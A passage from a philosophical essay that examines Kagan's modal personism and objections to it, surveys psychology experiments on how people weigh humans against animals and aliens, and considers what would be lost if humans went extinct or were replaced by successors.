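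The philosopher Gerald Lang poses a harder case for Kagan: a "pure racist" who makes no false claims and says that skin colour alone justifies treating people differently. By Kagan's definition, this man is not prejudiced. Kagan accepts that, but says that actual racists do not talk this way. Ross suspects that they look for respectable-sounding facts only because society condemns racism, and that speciesists face no similar pressure. If that is right, the contrast between racists and speciesists is partly a result of social pressure on how racists present their views.

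Kagan's definition is therefore too permissive. Samuel Director's *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends Kagan's conclusion with a different argument, noting that many philosophers found the original argument deeply unsatisfactory. But a failed defence of speciesism doesn't prove Singer's charge. Someone who believes that human beings count for more may have an intuition that still lacks the support it needs, which is common in ethics.

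### Superman, E.T. and the stubbed toe

Kagan doubts that many people are speciesists. He imagines Lex Luthor attacking Superman with Kryptonite. Superman is in agony and may soon die, and nobody except Luthor thinks this matters less because Superman belongs to another species. Nor do people watching E.T. on his sickbed reflect that he isn't *Homo sapiens*. Jaquet explains that Kagan takes these reactions as evidence against both indexical and absolute speciesism. Superman and E.T. are persons, like ordinary human adults, so Kagan suggests that our real view is some form of personism.

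Superman is not an ideal test because he looks and behaves almost exactly like us, as one reader pointed out in a comment on Oxford Uehiro's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a blog post about Kagan's lecture. The reader compared Kagan's argument to a white person citing a friend with a tan as proof of not being racist. E.T. is a better example in this respect, although the film is designed to make the audience love him.

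Jaquet objects more generally that people who count E.T. as an equal might still discount the interests of pigs because pigs aren't human. He compares them to Barb, an imaginary white woman who is rude to Black people and is obviously a racist, but thinks she can't be one because she has nothing against Asians and Latinos. Jaquet also cites survey evidence that many people would not treat intelligent aliens as equals. The Superman example therefore can't show that species never influences our judgments. But if we judge on reflection that Superman's pain and death matter fully, then being human is not necessary for mattering fully. Anyone who defends the value of the human species has to base it on something other than a lower moral status for all other beings.

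The blog post objects to personism on different grounds. It argues that all that matters about suffering is how unpleasant it is, and that the sufferer's rationality is as irrelevant as race or sex. Being a person may matter for the right to vote, or for the kind of respect that makes it possible to be rude to a colleague but not to a dog. It doesn't follow that being a person matters for pain too, since Kagan himself warns in *The additive fallacy* that a factor can count in one setting and not in another.

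Kagan's intuition is that a human's toothache matters more than an equally painful toothache in a mouse. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, explains this without appealing to a difference in moral status. A toothache stops a human from working, thinking and enjoying the company of friends in ways no mouse can, so the human has more welfare at stake. To remove this difference, Lloyd imagines a human and a dog who each stub a toe and feel equal pain that is unexpected, brief and immediately forgotten. He judges that the two pains matter equally. Kagan at first told him that he agreed, but later wrote that he was inclined to think the human's pain counted for more, though he felt this less strongly than in the toothache case. This is weak support for a difference in status in cases of ordinary pain, but rights might be different. Lloyd grants that many people would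 harvest one rabbit's organs to save five rabbits but would never do this to a human.

### From a person species to a possible person

Personism on its own gives the impaired infant no more weight than an animal with a similar mind. Yet most people think it would be worse to perform a painful experiment on her than on the animal. Kagan explains this by saying that she belongs to a "person species", one whose typical adult members are persons. He would give the same consideration to an impaired Martian if typical adult Martians were persons, so being human is enough to qualify but isn't required.

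Kagan uses "typical" to mean what is generic to a species, not what is most common in it. The generic lion has hair, he says, even if a disease leaves most lions bald. He also argues that the relevant group is the species, not the genus or some other category. If every species in a genus but one consisted of persons, he thinks an animal from that one species would gain nothing from being related to them.

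Ross challenges this reasoning by applying it to A. M. Lightner's novel *The Day of the Drones*, which describes a society modelled on bees where the typical female is a person and the typical male is not. On this reasoning, a male would gain nothing from having clever sisters, and an impaired female would count for more than an ordinary male with the same kind of mind. In another of Ross's cases, nearly all chimpanzees have become persons, but one is born with the mind of a present-day chimpanzee. If the generic chimpanzee is still not a person, this one counts for less than an impaired human with the same abilities, although each is an exception among persons.

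These cases are awkward for any view that treats the group itself as important. Lloyd describes another, in which a scientist edits everyone's genes and splits humanity into two species, A-humans and B-humans, who can no longer interbreed but are otherwise unchanged. In the next generation, every A-human is born with a severe, heritable impairment through an extremely unlikely coincidence of mutations, while only a few B-humans are born with it. If status depended on the typical capacities of one's species, the impaired A-humans would have a lower status than B-humans with the same impairment.

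But Kagan's considered view is that species matters because it indicates whether an individual could have been a person. The infant is not a person but could have been one, whereas an ordinary dog could not. This view, modal personism, gives impaired A-humans and B-humans the same status because both could have been persons if the mutations had not occurred. It can probably handle Ross's chimpanzee too, since an animal whose parents and siblings are persons could presumably have been one herself.

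Moving from the species to the individual also affects Singer's reply. Singer agreed that it is not speciesist to give extra weight to members of a species whose typical adults are persons, but said that natural law ethicists have long defended this view and that there is already an extensive literature against it. The appeal to what the individual herself could have been is less familiar. It also means that species membership no longer matters morally in itself, because it is only evidence of what someone's life could have been.

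### Who could have been a person?

McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, calls Kagan's arguments the best defence so far of the moral significance of belonging to the human species, but he doubts that they cover the people Kagan wants to protect. McMahan believes that each of us is essentially an embodied mind, a being with the capacity for consciousness. Someone who irreversibly lost that capacity would cease to exist, even if a living human organism remained. By the same reasoning, something that was never capable of consciousness could not have been one of us. An infant born without cerebral hemispheres therefore could not have been a person, although a person could have existed in that body.

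On this view, the impaired infant is a modal person only if her brain damage came after she first became capable of consciousness. McMahan thinks that in most severe cases the physical basis for becoming a person is lost before then, so Kagan's category would have few members. He admits that this objection rests on a controversial theory of what we are. Anyone who thinks we are human organisms can reply that the organism has existed from the start and could have developed normally.

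Impairments caused by genes raise a problem even on that assumption. In 2016 Kagan doubted that a small genetic change would have produced a different individual. But if an infant could not have existed without the genes that caused her impairment, she could never have been a person. Kagan had the intuition that such an infant would count for no more than an animal with a similar mind.

DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, finds this hard to believe. He compares two infants who lack cerebral hemispheres, one because of an accident in the womb and the other because of genes assumed to be essential to its identity. Their condition is the same and neither will become a person, yet only the first is a modal person. Jaquet describes a similar pair: Grace is severely impaired because something went wrong when she was an embryo, and Jane is equally impaired because of her genes.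 None of the people Jaquet asked shared Kagan's view that Jane matters much less.

Jaquet's pair, Grace and Jane, is a better test than DeGrazia's infants because Grace and Jane have interests that can conflict. If they both have an earache and there is medicine for only one, it seems absurd for the nurse to look up the cause of their impairments before deciding who gets it. DeGrazia's infants feel nothing, so it is unclear what a higher status would entitle one of them to. He makes a similar point about a mouse that loses the chance of sentience before birth. Saying that such a mouse has moral status can't mean that its pain matters, because it feels none.

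Kagan has since taken a firmer line in his book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), where he is inclined to deny that anyone's original genes are essential to them, so that Jane could have been a person after all. Lloyd notes that Kagan does not explain why, though other philosophers have offered arguments. The denial removes most or all of the unwelcome difference between Grace and Jane, though someone may still ask which of them came closer to being a person.

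### Healthy babies and enhanced dogs

In the narrow sense, modal persons are non-persons who could have been persons but can no longer become persons. This excludes healthy newborns, who still can. McMahan thinks this exclusion is arbitrary. If the fact that someone could have become a person raises her status, still being able to become one should raise a newborn's status at least as much. Otherwise an infant without cerebral hemispheres might have a higher status than a healthy baby, which nobody believes.

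Kagan saw the problem and wrote that one might widen the category to include potential persons. He also allowed that a non-person with a sufficiently more developed mind could count for more than a modal person. He added that modal personhood probably comes in degrees, depending on how close someone came to being a person.

McMahan replies that these concessions create a further problem. A foetus late in pregnancy is much closer to being a person than a severely impaired adult who has lost the chance to become one. If closeness matters, and their present minds are roughly alike, the foetus's interests should count for more. A late abortion might then be more serious than killing the adult to relieve carers who found him a burden, which McMahan expects most people to find highly counterintuitive.

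The wider category also includes other animals. McMahan imagines inserting a gene sequence into a dog that makes new brain tissue grow, so that the dog becomes noticeably more intelligent each month and after several years is a person. DeGrazia answers the objection that somebody else has replaced the original dog by noting that, on this reasoning, you were never a newborn baby, since you too became a person gradually. Once such a treatment exists, any normal dog will be a being that might have been a person. Dogs would then rank above humans with genetic conditions so severe that no treatment could have made them persons.

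McMahan thinks the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic potential is a matter of degree. A baby's potential to become a person could be called intrinsic because the baby only has to grow up, and a dog's extrinsic because the dog needs an injection. Babies also need years of feeding and conversation before they become persons, though these bring out what is already there more than the injection does.

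Kagan's other defence is that the possibility is remote: a dog could have been a person only if science had advanced much faster, so dogs are very weak modal persons. This works for now, but Jaquet supposes that by 2040 scientists have tested a safe enhancement on fish and then reserved it for human patients. Every fish in the sea would then be a modal person, though its mind would be unchanged, and it is hard to imagine anyone treating fish differently as a result. In Lloyd's version, a dog called Rover misses an intelligence treatment that most other dogs receive, because of a mix-up at the vet's. If modal status is all or nothing, there must be some level of uptake at which every untreated dog suddenly gains it. If it comes in degrees, Rover's status rises smoothly as other dogs are treated, which avoids the jump but still makes his importance depend on what happens to them.

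### Near misses

These cases would be less damaging to Kagan's view if he could explain why it matters that somebody could have been a person. He suggests that a general account of "modal goods" may explain it, since it is often rational to feel more regret about missing out on something when it could easily have happened. DeGrazia agrees about regret. A fan whose team loses on the final kick suffers more if the ball bounces off the upright than if it misses widely, but the team gets no points for a kick that could have gone in. Similarly, we may regret that the infant is not a person, and regret it more because she came so close to being one, without thinking that her status is higher than her actual condition would give her.

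Roberts (2018), in *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, doubts that anyone will find a reason to accept modal personism beyond brute intuition. Kagan himself said he was not confident of an adequate defence and presented the view only as worth further consideration.

Lloyd thinks the most promising defence appeals to luck. If status depended only on actual capacities, an accident in the womb could take away nearly all the importance someone would otherwise have had, and it seems unfair for bad luck to matter that much. But this defence works only if bad luck depends on how close someone came to something better. Lloyd imagines two poor children, one whose parents lost their fortune on the stock market just before her birth and one whose family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, but that doesn't give her a stronger claim to help.

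If a genetic fluke gave a dog named Romulus the mind of an ordinary human adult, Kagan says, his status should be as high as ours, and his narrow escape from an ordinary dog's life would take nothing away from it. That seems right, but the defence has not yet explained why good luck may raise someone's status so much if bad luck must not lower it very far.

Lloyd also offers an explanation of why near misses seem important. Suppose Bill Gates visits your office and hands out hundred-dollar bills while you are out buying coffee. You would probably be annoyed for the rest of the day, and the annoyance is bad for you. But a perfectly stoical colleague who was in the coffee queue with you is no worse off than if Gates had stayed at home. The infant will never know what she missed, so she won't be annoyed either.

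Lloyd concludes that anyone who ranks humans above other animals faces a dilemma. If status depends on actual capacities, some impaired humans rank no higher than dogs. If it depends on species or on possible lives, these people keep their status, but only because of facts so far removed from what they are like that it is a mystery why those facts matter. Lloyd prefers to avoid the problem by adopting unitarianism, the view that everyone who counts at all has the same status. On this view, the infant's pain and the dog's pain matter as much as anyone's.

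Smolkin (2019), in *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, rejects Kagan's account of prejudice and his argument that most people aren't speciesists, but still defends the best version of modal personism he can find. He answers several objections to it and raises others that he thinks are harder to answer.

Jaquet is more critical of the view. He thinks it has implausible results both for humans who are not modal persons and for animals who are, and that it rests on the kind of common intuition about animals that he distrusts. But the intuition about the infant concerns more than animals, because people also want her to have the protection that other children have. She might have that protection, whatever her status, because she is somebody's daughter and was born among people who have reason to look after her.

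### Putting status into a sum

Kagan's *How to Count Animals, more or less* develops the view into a general theory of status. According to Jeff Sebo's review, an individual's status in this theory rises with its capacities for well-being and agency, what it can still become, and what it could have been. Healthy babies therefore gain status from their future, as McMahan wanted. Kagan suggests that we could calculate the value of someone's well-being by multiplying its amount by their degree of status.

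Kagan keeps his theory from ranking clever people above slow ones by arguing that moral rules have to suit the limited minds and motives of those who live by them. He concludes that we should work with perhaps five or six levels of moral status and put all ordinary persons on the same one. Sebo admires the book but rejects its hierarchy. He thinks we underestimate what animals can feel and do, and may mistake special duties arising from our relationships with other humans for a difference in status.

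Kagan developed this formula to compare humans with other animals. The following application to extinction is an inference from his view, not an argument he makes. In this example, persons have an illustrative weight of 1, modal persons 0.5 and other animals 0.1. The first population has 1,000 humans. Of these, 990 are persons with a lifetime welfare of 50 each, and 10 are so severely impaired that they can never become persons, with a welfare of 20 each. The second population has 1,000 Martians with the same mixture of minds and welfare. In the third, 10 dogs replace the impaired Martians.

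| Population | Persons | The other ten | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 990 × 50 × 1 = 49,500 | 10 × 20 × 0.5 = 100 | 49,600 |
| Martians | 990 × 50 × 1 = 49,500 | 10 × 20 × 0.5 = 100 | 49,600 |
| Martians and ten dogs | 990 × 50 × 1 = 49,500 | 10 × 20 × 0.1 = 20 | 49,520 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If humans die out and nobody replaces them, the future loses 49,600 in value. If Martians replace them, it loses nothing, so v(1,1) − v(0,1) is zero. This result holds for any weights that apply equally to both species, as modal personism requires. The population with dogs falls 80 short because none of the dogs could have been a person. Ten impaired Martians would make up that shortfall as well as ten impaired humans would.

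The critics' disagreement with Kagan affects only that 80. Lloyd and Sebo would give everyone a weight of 1, which makes the total 49,700 for each of the three inhabited futures. DeGrazia doubts that the impaired ten gain any weight from what they could have been, and if their weight drops to 0.1, each total becomes 49,520. The human and Martian totals are equal whoever is right about the infant.

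Species membership affects the sum only as a sign of what an existing individual could have been. If there are no humans, the sign applies to nobody, so the absence of the species itself does not change the sum. Children who were never conceived are not modal persons. Unlike the impaired infant, they never existed and so could not miss the chance to become persons. Their happiness would have added to the total in a future where they lived, just as Martian children's happiness would in a future with Martians.

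A higher weight is also no reason to want more individuals who have it, because it multiplies whatever welfare they have, including misery. An impaired human with a welfare of −20 contributes −10, while a dog in the same state contributes −2. If the impaired humans had been persons with a welfare of 50 each, the human total would have been 50,000. Status in this sense makes it more urgent to treat someone well. It differs from the value that a cathedral or an old language might have simply by surviving.

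On this view, our replacement could even be better than our survival. Suppose the Martians have richer minds than ours and each of their persons has a weight of 1.5 on Kagan's theory. With welfare unchanged, their persons contribute 74,250 and the value of their future exceeds that of ours by 24,750. Kagan has no principle that would keep humans at the top. He accepts that superior beings would count for more than we do, but adds that they would still have strong duties towards us, so their higher status would not permit them to kill us. Because he proposes only a few broad levels of status, they might share ours, but only because finer distinctions are too hard to live by.

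Modal personism could still rank humans who had lost their reason above equally contented sheep, since those humans could have been persons, but it would rank Martians who had lost theirs just as highly. Someone who thinks that a future without *Homo sapiens* is missing something may add a separate term to the sum for the species itself. Kagan's view allows this, because it is about how much individuals count. But the extra term needs a separate argument, and the infant's claim on us, however strong, can't provide one.

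## How people judge species and extinction in experiments

Kagan doubts that many people are speciesists, a guess he supported by asking for a show of hands about Superman. Psychologists have since asked several thousand people similar questions, and Jaquet uses their results to argue that Kagan guessed wrong.

Part of the disagreement is about what a speciesist is. Jaquet argues that someone can respect E.T. and still discount pigs, and that speciesism, like much racism, need not involve any belief about whose interests count. But he also denies that most people would treat E.T. as an equal, which experiments can test.

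### Humans, chimpanzees and Atlans

In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) recruited 2,217 American adults for six online experiments and analysed the answers of the 1,919 who passed their checks. In most of the experiments, participants said which of two individuals in need they should help when they could help only one. They could also answer that both choices were equally right, or that they should flip a coin.

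One experiment compared chimpanzees with cognitively impaired humans. Participants read that a chimpanzee and a human at the same cognitive level had the same mental capacities, and that all could suffer equally. When both had the higher level, 78% favoured the human. When only the chimpanzee had the higher level, 66% still favoured the human and 14% favoured the chimpanzee. In a second experiment, some chimpanzees had human or superhuman minds. When the chimpanzee and the human had equal minds, 70% favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had the more advanced mind, 53% did.

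Mental capacity affected people's choices, but less than species did, and people applied it unevenly. In the first experiment, 48% would save the cleverer of two chimpanzees, but only 32% the cleverer of two humans.

Chimpanzees are animals, but Kagan's examples were aliens, so for another experiment the researchers invented an extraterrestrial species, the Atlans. One group of participants read that typical Atlans had minds like ours, though a few were severely disabled. A second group read that typical Atlans had minds like monkeys', though a few were exceptionally clever. A third group read about monkeys, a few of them exceptionally clever. When typical Atlans were as clever as humans, 55% of participants favoured the human, 36% would flip a coin and 9% favoured the Atlan. When the choice was between a human and a monkey, 85% favoured the human.

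These figures are averages over four dilemmas, two of which involved unequal minds, but Jaquet cites them as though they compared a human with an alien or an ape of similar ability. A later experiment, in which all the characters had advanced minds, does provide the figure he needs. In that experiment, 56% thought a human rescuer should save a human rather than an Atlan, 43% favoured tossing a coin and 1% favoured saving the Atlan. Kagan therefore seems to have been wrong about how people choose when he said that surely not many people would count Superman for less.

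There is also evidence against modal personism, his explanation of people's attitudes. An Atlan with a monkey's mind could have been a person if her species normally consists of persons, but presumably not if her whole species has such minds. Modal personism implies that she counts for more in the first case, but participants made no significant distinction between the two. The researchers were testing an older idea, that status depends on the typical mind of one's species. Their result is not decisive against modal personism, because they checked only whether participants had understood what a typical Atlan was like.

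We also can't tell how much weight people give to species from a choice between one human and one Atlan. Someone who thinks the two matter almost equally might still use species to decide between them. People didn't have to weigh Superman's agony against a human's, so they could care about all of it and still save a human first.

### Loyalty or higher worth

People who save the human may think that humans are worth more, or only that we should favor our own species. To distinguish between these explanations, Caviola and colleagues varied the rescuer's species and added another alien species, the Bredlans, whose minds were as advanced as those of the other species. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose each answer.

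| Rescuer | Who needs help | Save the first | Flip a coin | Save the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human or Atlan | 55.8 | 43.2 | 1.0 |
| Atlan | Atlan or human | 40.1 | 46.3 | 13.6 |
| Human | Atlan or Bredlan | 2.9 | 95.2 | 1.9 |
| Atlan | Human or Bredlan | 18.2 | 71.8 | 10.0 |

Many participants evidently thought that Atlans may favour Atlans just as humans may favour humans. This is the indexical speciesism that Williams's defence of loyalty suggests. The last row best tests whether people also rank humans higher in an absolute sense, because the Atlan belongs to neither party's species. Only 18% wanted the Atlan to save the human, and 10% chose the Bredlan. The researchers conclude that only a minority of people have an absolute bias towards humans.

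Kagan meant to deny both kinds of speciesism. He was probably wrong about loyalty to one's own species and closer to the truth about absolute worth, at least when the non-humans are as intelligent as humans. An experiment with chimpanzees gives weaker support for the same conclusion. When participants had to pick a side, 79% said a human rescuer should feed trapped humans rather than equally capable chimpanzees, and 60% said a chimpanzee rescuer should feed the chimpanzees.

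If most people's preference for humans is loyalty, it is little evidence that v(1,1) is greater than v(0,1). But the experiments concern individuals, and someone might flip a coin to choose between a human and an Atlan and still be sorry if there were no more humans. Similarly, a lifeguard can ignore what language swimmers speak and still hope that no language dies out.

In the last experiment, the researchers asked about harm as well as help. Of the participants who had to choose whom to help, 63% favoured a human over an Atlan, but only 35% of those asked about harm would actively harm an Atlan to help a human. When a monkey replaced the Atlan, the figures were 82% and 57%. This fits McMahan's view that a special relation can strengthen our reasons to help without doing much to justify harm. The comparison is imperfect because participants asked about harm could avoid it by doing nothing,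 whereas those asked about help had to act either way.

The gap between monkeys and Atlans is odd, since participants rated the typical minds of the two about equally. However, they saw monkeys as much more animal-like. Caviola and colleagues suggest that some people are particularly biased against animals, though they call this finding exploratory. If they are right, Kagan's choice of E.T. as an example favored his argument.

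### Species as a shortcut

A defender of Kagan could say that people look at species only because it is a quick guide to a being's mind, just as airlines set an age limit for pilots because age is easier to check than failing eyesight. The philosopher Stijn Bruers argues that people do use species this way, pointing out that those asked to justify favouring humans usually mention intelligence.

Jaquet replies by imagining glasses through which persons shine and other creatures don't. The glasses occasionally make mistakes, but they identify persons more reliably than species membership does. If people cared only about personhood, they would use the glasses and give humans who didn't shine the same bad treatment they now give animals. It is hard to believe that they would. Jaquet thinks people mention intelligence because they need a respectable reason for something they would do anyway.

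He also considers whether the shortcut has become a habit, like a fear of snakes that persists after someone learns which snakes are harmless. He doubts that this happened, since language would have been a better guide to personhood than species. Even if it had, people would now be responding to species itself, which is enough to make them speciesists, just as a man who looks down on Black people is a racist however he came to do so.

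The glasses are evidence against the view that people care only about actual persons, but weaker evidence against modal personism, which already covers many of the humans who don't shine. The Speciesism Scale, a questionnaire from Caviola, Everett and Faber's *The moral standing of animals* (2019), has the same limitation. One of its statements is "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." A speciesist would agree, but so might a modal personist who was thinking of ordinary animals.

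The scale does predict behaviour. Caviola reports in *The Psychology of Speciesism* that people with higher scores were more willing to give time to homeless people than to a campaign for chimpanzees' rights, and tended to choose a meat snack over a vegetarian one. People also preferred helping a severely mentally disabled human to helping a chimpanzee, even when they believed that the chimpanzee was more intelligent and could suffer more. Singer's critics can't explain this preference by the actual characteristics of the human and the chimpanzee, but Kagan could still appeal to what the human might have been. The Atlans are therefore a better test of Kagan's view than either the scale or the comparison with the chimpanzee.

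Scores on the speciesism scale rise with racism, sexism and homophobia and fall with empathy. Caviola calls the research purely descriptive, but suggests that the link with racism might make us question speciesism too. That may be a reason to question it, but two attitudes can be correlated when only one of them is wrong. If racists turned out to be unusually devoted to their families, that wouldn't show that family devotion is wrong.

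### Children on sinking boats

Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 622 people, including children aged five to nine, whether to save humans or animals, in varying numbers. Almost all the adults would save one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most of the children would save ten pigs rather than one person.

Dogs and pigs differ from us in mind as well as species, so the children might only have cared less about intelligence. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tested this by telling children and adults a story about magical snow that had long ago made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. All of them could feel equally. Participants then chose which of two sinking boats to save. The researchers scored each choice −1 for the person, 0 for "can't decide" and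 +1 for the monkey. When a clever person was up against an equally clever monkey, American adults averaged −0.62 and American children −0.14. In Spain, adults averaged −0.60 and children −0.18. When the monkey was cleverer than any human, children in both countries leaned towards the monkey, while adults still leaned slightly towards the person.

The Spanish participants also had to choose between saving one clever person and five equally clever monkeys. The adults were almost evenly split, with an average of 0.16 that leaned slightly towards the monkeys. This is far from saving one human rather than a hundred dogs. Equal intelligence probably explains some of the difference, but the story or the sample must have mattered too, because the adults averaged only −0.15, a slight leaning towards the human, when the five monkeys were ordinary.

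These experiments compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they grew up, but they suggest that the preference for humans gets stronger with age, at least in Western countries. That alone doesn't count against the preference. Young children are also bad at being fair to strangers and have to learn it, and we don't dismiss fairness for that reason.

The number of participants who share a moral view doesn't show whether it is mistaken. If every participant had saved the human, Singer could still have called the choice a universal prejudice, and if everyone had flipped a coin, Williams could have said that they had forgotten whose side they were on. Caviola and colleagues say in *Humans first* that such findings can help indirectly, by showing that an intuition depends on something that all sides consider irrelevant. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk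 utilitarian about animals?*, also discuss whether learning where our intuitions about animals come from could discredit them.

According to Jaquet, the feeling that humans have a special worth most likely comes from the general human tendency to favour one's own group. If so, the feeling is poor evidence of that worth, because group bias would produce it whether or not the worth was real. This is less of a problem for Williams, who already described the human prejudice as a kind of group loyalty, but he would still have to show that the loyalty is a good one.

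### The last twenty per cent

Participants in all these experiments chose whom to help. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) studied judgments of extinction itself, using a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The researchers asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. The researchers then asked those people which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% dying and everyone dying. They counted anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

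Parfit thought the last step was the greater loss but expected most people to disagree, and most did. The researchers also tried four other versions, and the table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad in each.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23 | 19 |
| Zebras die | 44 | 35 |
| People become sterile | 47 | 29 |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50 | 39 |
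| People die, but survival would lead to a wonderful future | 77 | 67 |

The three-quarters of people in the top row who did not find extinction uniquely bad may still think it adds a lot to the badness of the deaths. Suppose that the deaths of everyone alive have a badness of D and that extinction adds a further E, for a total of D + E. Then the first 80% of deaths have a badness of 0.8D, and the last step has a badness of 0.2D + E. The last step is worse only if E is greater than 0.6D. In a world of eight billion people, 0.6D is the badness of 4.8 billion deaths, so a person who thought extinction added as much as four billion deaths would count as not finding it uniquely bad.

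The same arithmetic helps explain the zebra result. People probably care less about the deaths of individual zebras, so a much smaller E is enough to change the answer. Schubert and colleagues similarly attribute the result to a weaker focus on the victims. Their zebra version comes closest to asking about a species apart from persons, and it suggests that many people want zebras to continue to exist. But people may want this for the sake of future zebras, the savannah or future safaris, and none of those reasons would apply straightforwardly to *Homo sapiens*.

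Nobody is killed in the sterilization version, so it is closer to the quiet ending in which the last humans die of old age. But it also leaves billions of people unable to have children, and some participants may have been thinking of those people's disappointment. In the American sample, the result did not differ significantly from that of the version where people are killed.

E also combines several losses, because when everyone dies, the species ends along with all future lives, science and music. In the version with the wonderful future, participants read that after extinction all human knowledge and culture would be lost for ever. Non-human successors could have preserved that knowledge and had equally happy lives. The high figures in the bottom row therefore show how much people value a good future, but not whether they think it has to be human.

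People who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause answered differently from the public. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. These 24 might all have been thinking of the lost future lives, in which case they would not object if Martians lived those lives instead.

### The question about successors

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked more directly whether extinction within about a century would be good, bad or neither. In two American samples, 69% and 66% said it would be bad, as did 70% in a Chinese sample. Most of the rest said neither. When participants in one American survey rated possible reasons, the ones they endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, a failure of our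 duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die.

None of these three reasons refers to the species. Nonhuman successors could continue human progress, and extinction could be painless. The duty to future generations is harder to interpret, because people may have meant future humans or just whoever comes next. Participants tended to consider extinction bad even without suffering, but most had assumed a catastrophe that killed everyone. One of the surveys defined extinction as no human being ever living again. Taken literally, this includes humans evolving into something else or being replaced by artificial persons, but probably few participants had that in mind.

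Neither Coleman and colleagues nor Schubert and colleagues report asking about successors, so their results don't show what the public thinks of replacement by artificial or enhanced beings. A survey of philosophers with roughly 50 questions, which Daily Nous announced in 2021, was more promising because the announcement included the questions of what we should think if a new species of humans replaced us, or if our extinction were entirely voluntary. The survey's results do not seem to have been published, and they would have needed careful reading anyway. One philosopher pointed out that the statement "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good" could mean that such a world would be better than nothing or better than a world with us in it. Another complained that many questions called for predictions nobody could make.

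A clearer survey could describe two equally good futures, only one of which contains humans, and let participants answer that neither is better. It would include separate questions about successors who descend from us and successors who don't. It could also change who makes the choice, as *Humans first* does with its rescuer, by asking which future a Bredlan historian with no ties to either population should prefer. Participants who chose the human future for themselves but said the historian should have no preference would be expressing loyalty to humans. If they said the historian should prefer it too, they would be claiming that *Homo sapiens* adds something to the world.

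## A virus that takes away human reason

The surveys about Atlans and Kagan's remarks about Superman concern persons who are not human, but Finneron-Burns describes the reverse. In her example, the "Stupid Virus" spreads across the Earth and removes everyone's ability to reason. Its victims are still *Homo sapiens* but no longer persons. They have no complex language and will never make art or music or discover anything. She adds that humans might reach the same state by depending so heavily on technology that they lost their intelligence, or by evolving to be very numerous but not at all bright.

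She expects many people to say that humanity has not survived. If they are right, humanity can't simply be the species, because the virus's victims still belong to it. She also infers that most people's special horror of extinction comes from the thought of losing what our species can do, and has little to do with *Homo sapiens* itself.

Parfit described people who think that a mere sum of happiness has little value, and that what matters most is science, art and progress towards a just world. For them, extinction would be terrible because the highest achievements are still to come. The virus would prevent those achievements as completely as an asteroid that killed everyone, so these people should not think the virus is better.

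"Humanity is over" is a natural thing to say about the virus even if the species has some value, so this reaction does not show that v(1,0), the value of a future with humans but no persons, is no higher than v(0,0), the value of a future with neither. Suppose again that persons are worth 100 and the species has a fixed value of 10. The virus then reduces the value of the future from 110 to 10, and the asteroid reduces it from 110 to 0. Someone who accepted these figures would see both as the end of nearly everything that mattered.

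A second disaster would be a better test. Long after the virus, when there is no hope of recovery, the last mindless humans die painlessly, and the same number of equally comfortable deer take over their pastures. Someone who gives the species a fixed value must count this as a further loss. A personist would not, and neither would someone who thinks the species has value only together with personhood, since on that view its value disappeared with the virus.

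Many people would probably feel some regret at the second disaster. But as Finneron-Burns notes, plenty of people lament the extinction of any species, and that kind of regret would give the mindless humans the same importance as gorillas. To find out whether *Homo sapiens* matters more than other species, we would have to ask whether its disappearance would be sadder than that of an equally rare ape with a similar mind.

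### Two survivors, wretched lives and forgotten ancestors

In three related cases, humans are still persons but have lost something else. In Finneron-Burns's Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman. The species continues, as do reason and speech, but nearly everybody has died and there will be no more scientific or cultural progress. A classical total utilitarian would think a few happy lives better than none, but Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would ask what the point was.

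Anyone who gives the existence of the species a fixed value of 10 units has to say that two people in a hut preserve all of it, which is awkward. A believer in species value might reply that a species, like a language with two remaining speakers, must be in reasonable health to be worth much. Personists and modal personists would both say that the loss consists of the billions of persons who died or will never live, and they would say the same about the last two Martians. We could also ask the Martians what the point was, so the case tells us little about the human species.

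In the Hell on Earth scenario, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps because of climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government. The species and its persons survive, and only flourishing is lost. If the misery has a value of −60, adding a species value of 10 brings the total to −50, so painless extinction, at 0, would be better. But if the misery is only −5, the total is +5. Someone who believes in fixed species value would then have to prefer that people go on living lives that are bad for them, because the species' value outweighs their misery.

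Frick (2017) avoids this result in *On the survival of humanity* by arguing that the value of humanity gives us reason to ensure that it survives in a flourishing state, not that it "grimly soldiers on". Finneron-Burns asks whether he means that humanity would end when flourishing did, or that it would continue without its value. She thinks that on either reading he should accept that extinction would not be bad in Hell on Earth. Personists who care only about welfare would agree. Those who believe in rights could agree too, while denying that anyone may kill the sufferers to bring about extinction. Modal personism doesn't change this, because the sufferers are already persons.

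The remaining case is Frick's world, in which each generation knows nothing of its predecessors. Humans there might hatch from eggs, with every generation dying before the next one hatches, but be as numerous, clever and happy as we are. The species is intact and there are plenty of persons, so neither people who think the species has value nor personists of either kind can explain what is missing in their usual way. Finneron-Burns suggests that what is missing is people's knowledge of, and connection to, earlier and later generations.

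That connection doesn't depend on biology. The hatchlings would lack it despite having entirely human genes, while non-human successors would have it if they kept our libraries and told stories about us. Anyone who finds the hatchlings' world sadly diminished therefore has some reason to welcome non-human successors who have that connection.

### Could the victims have been persons?

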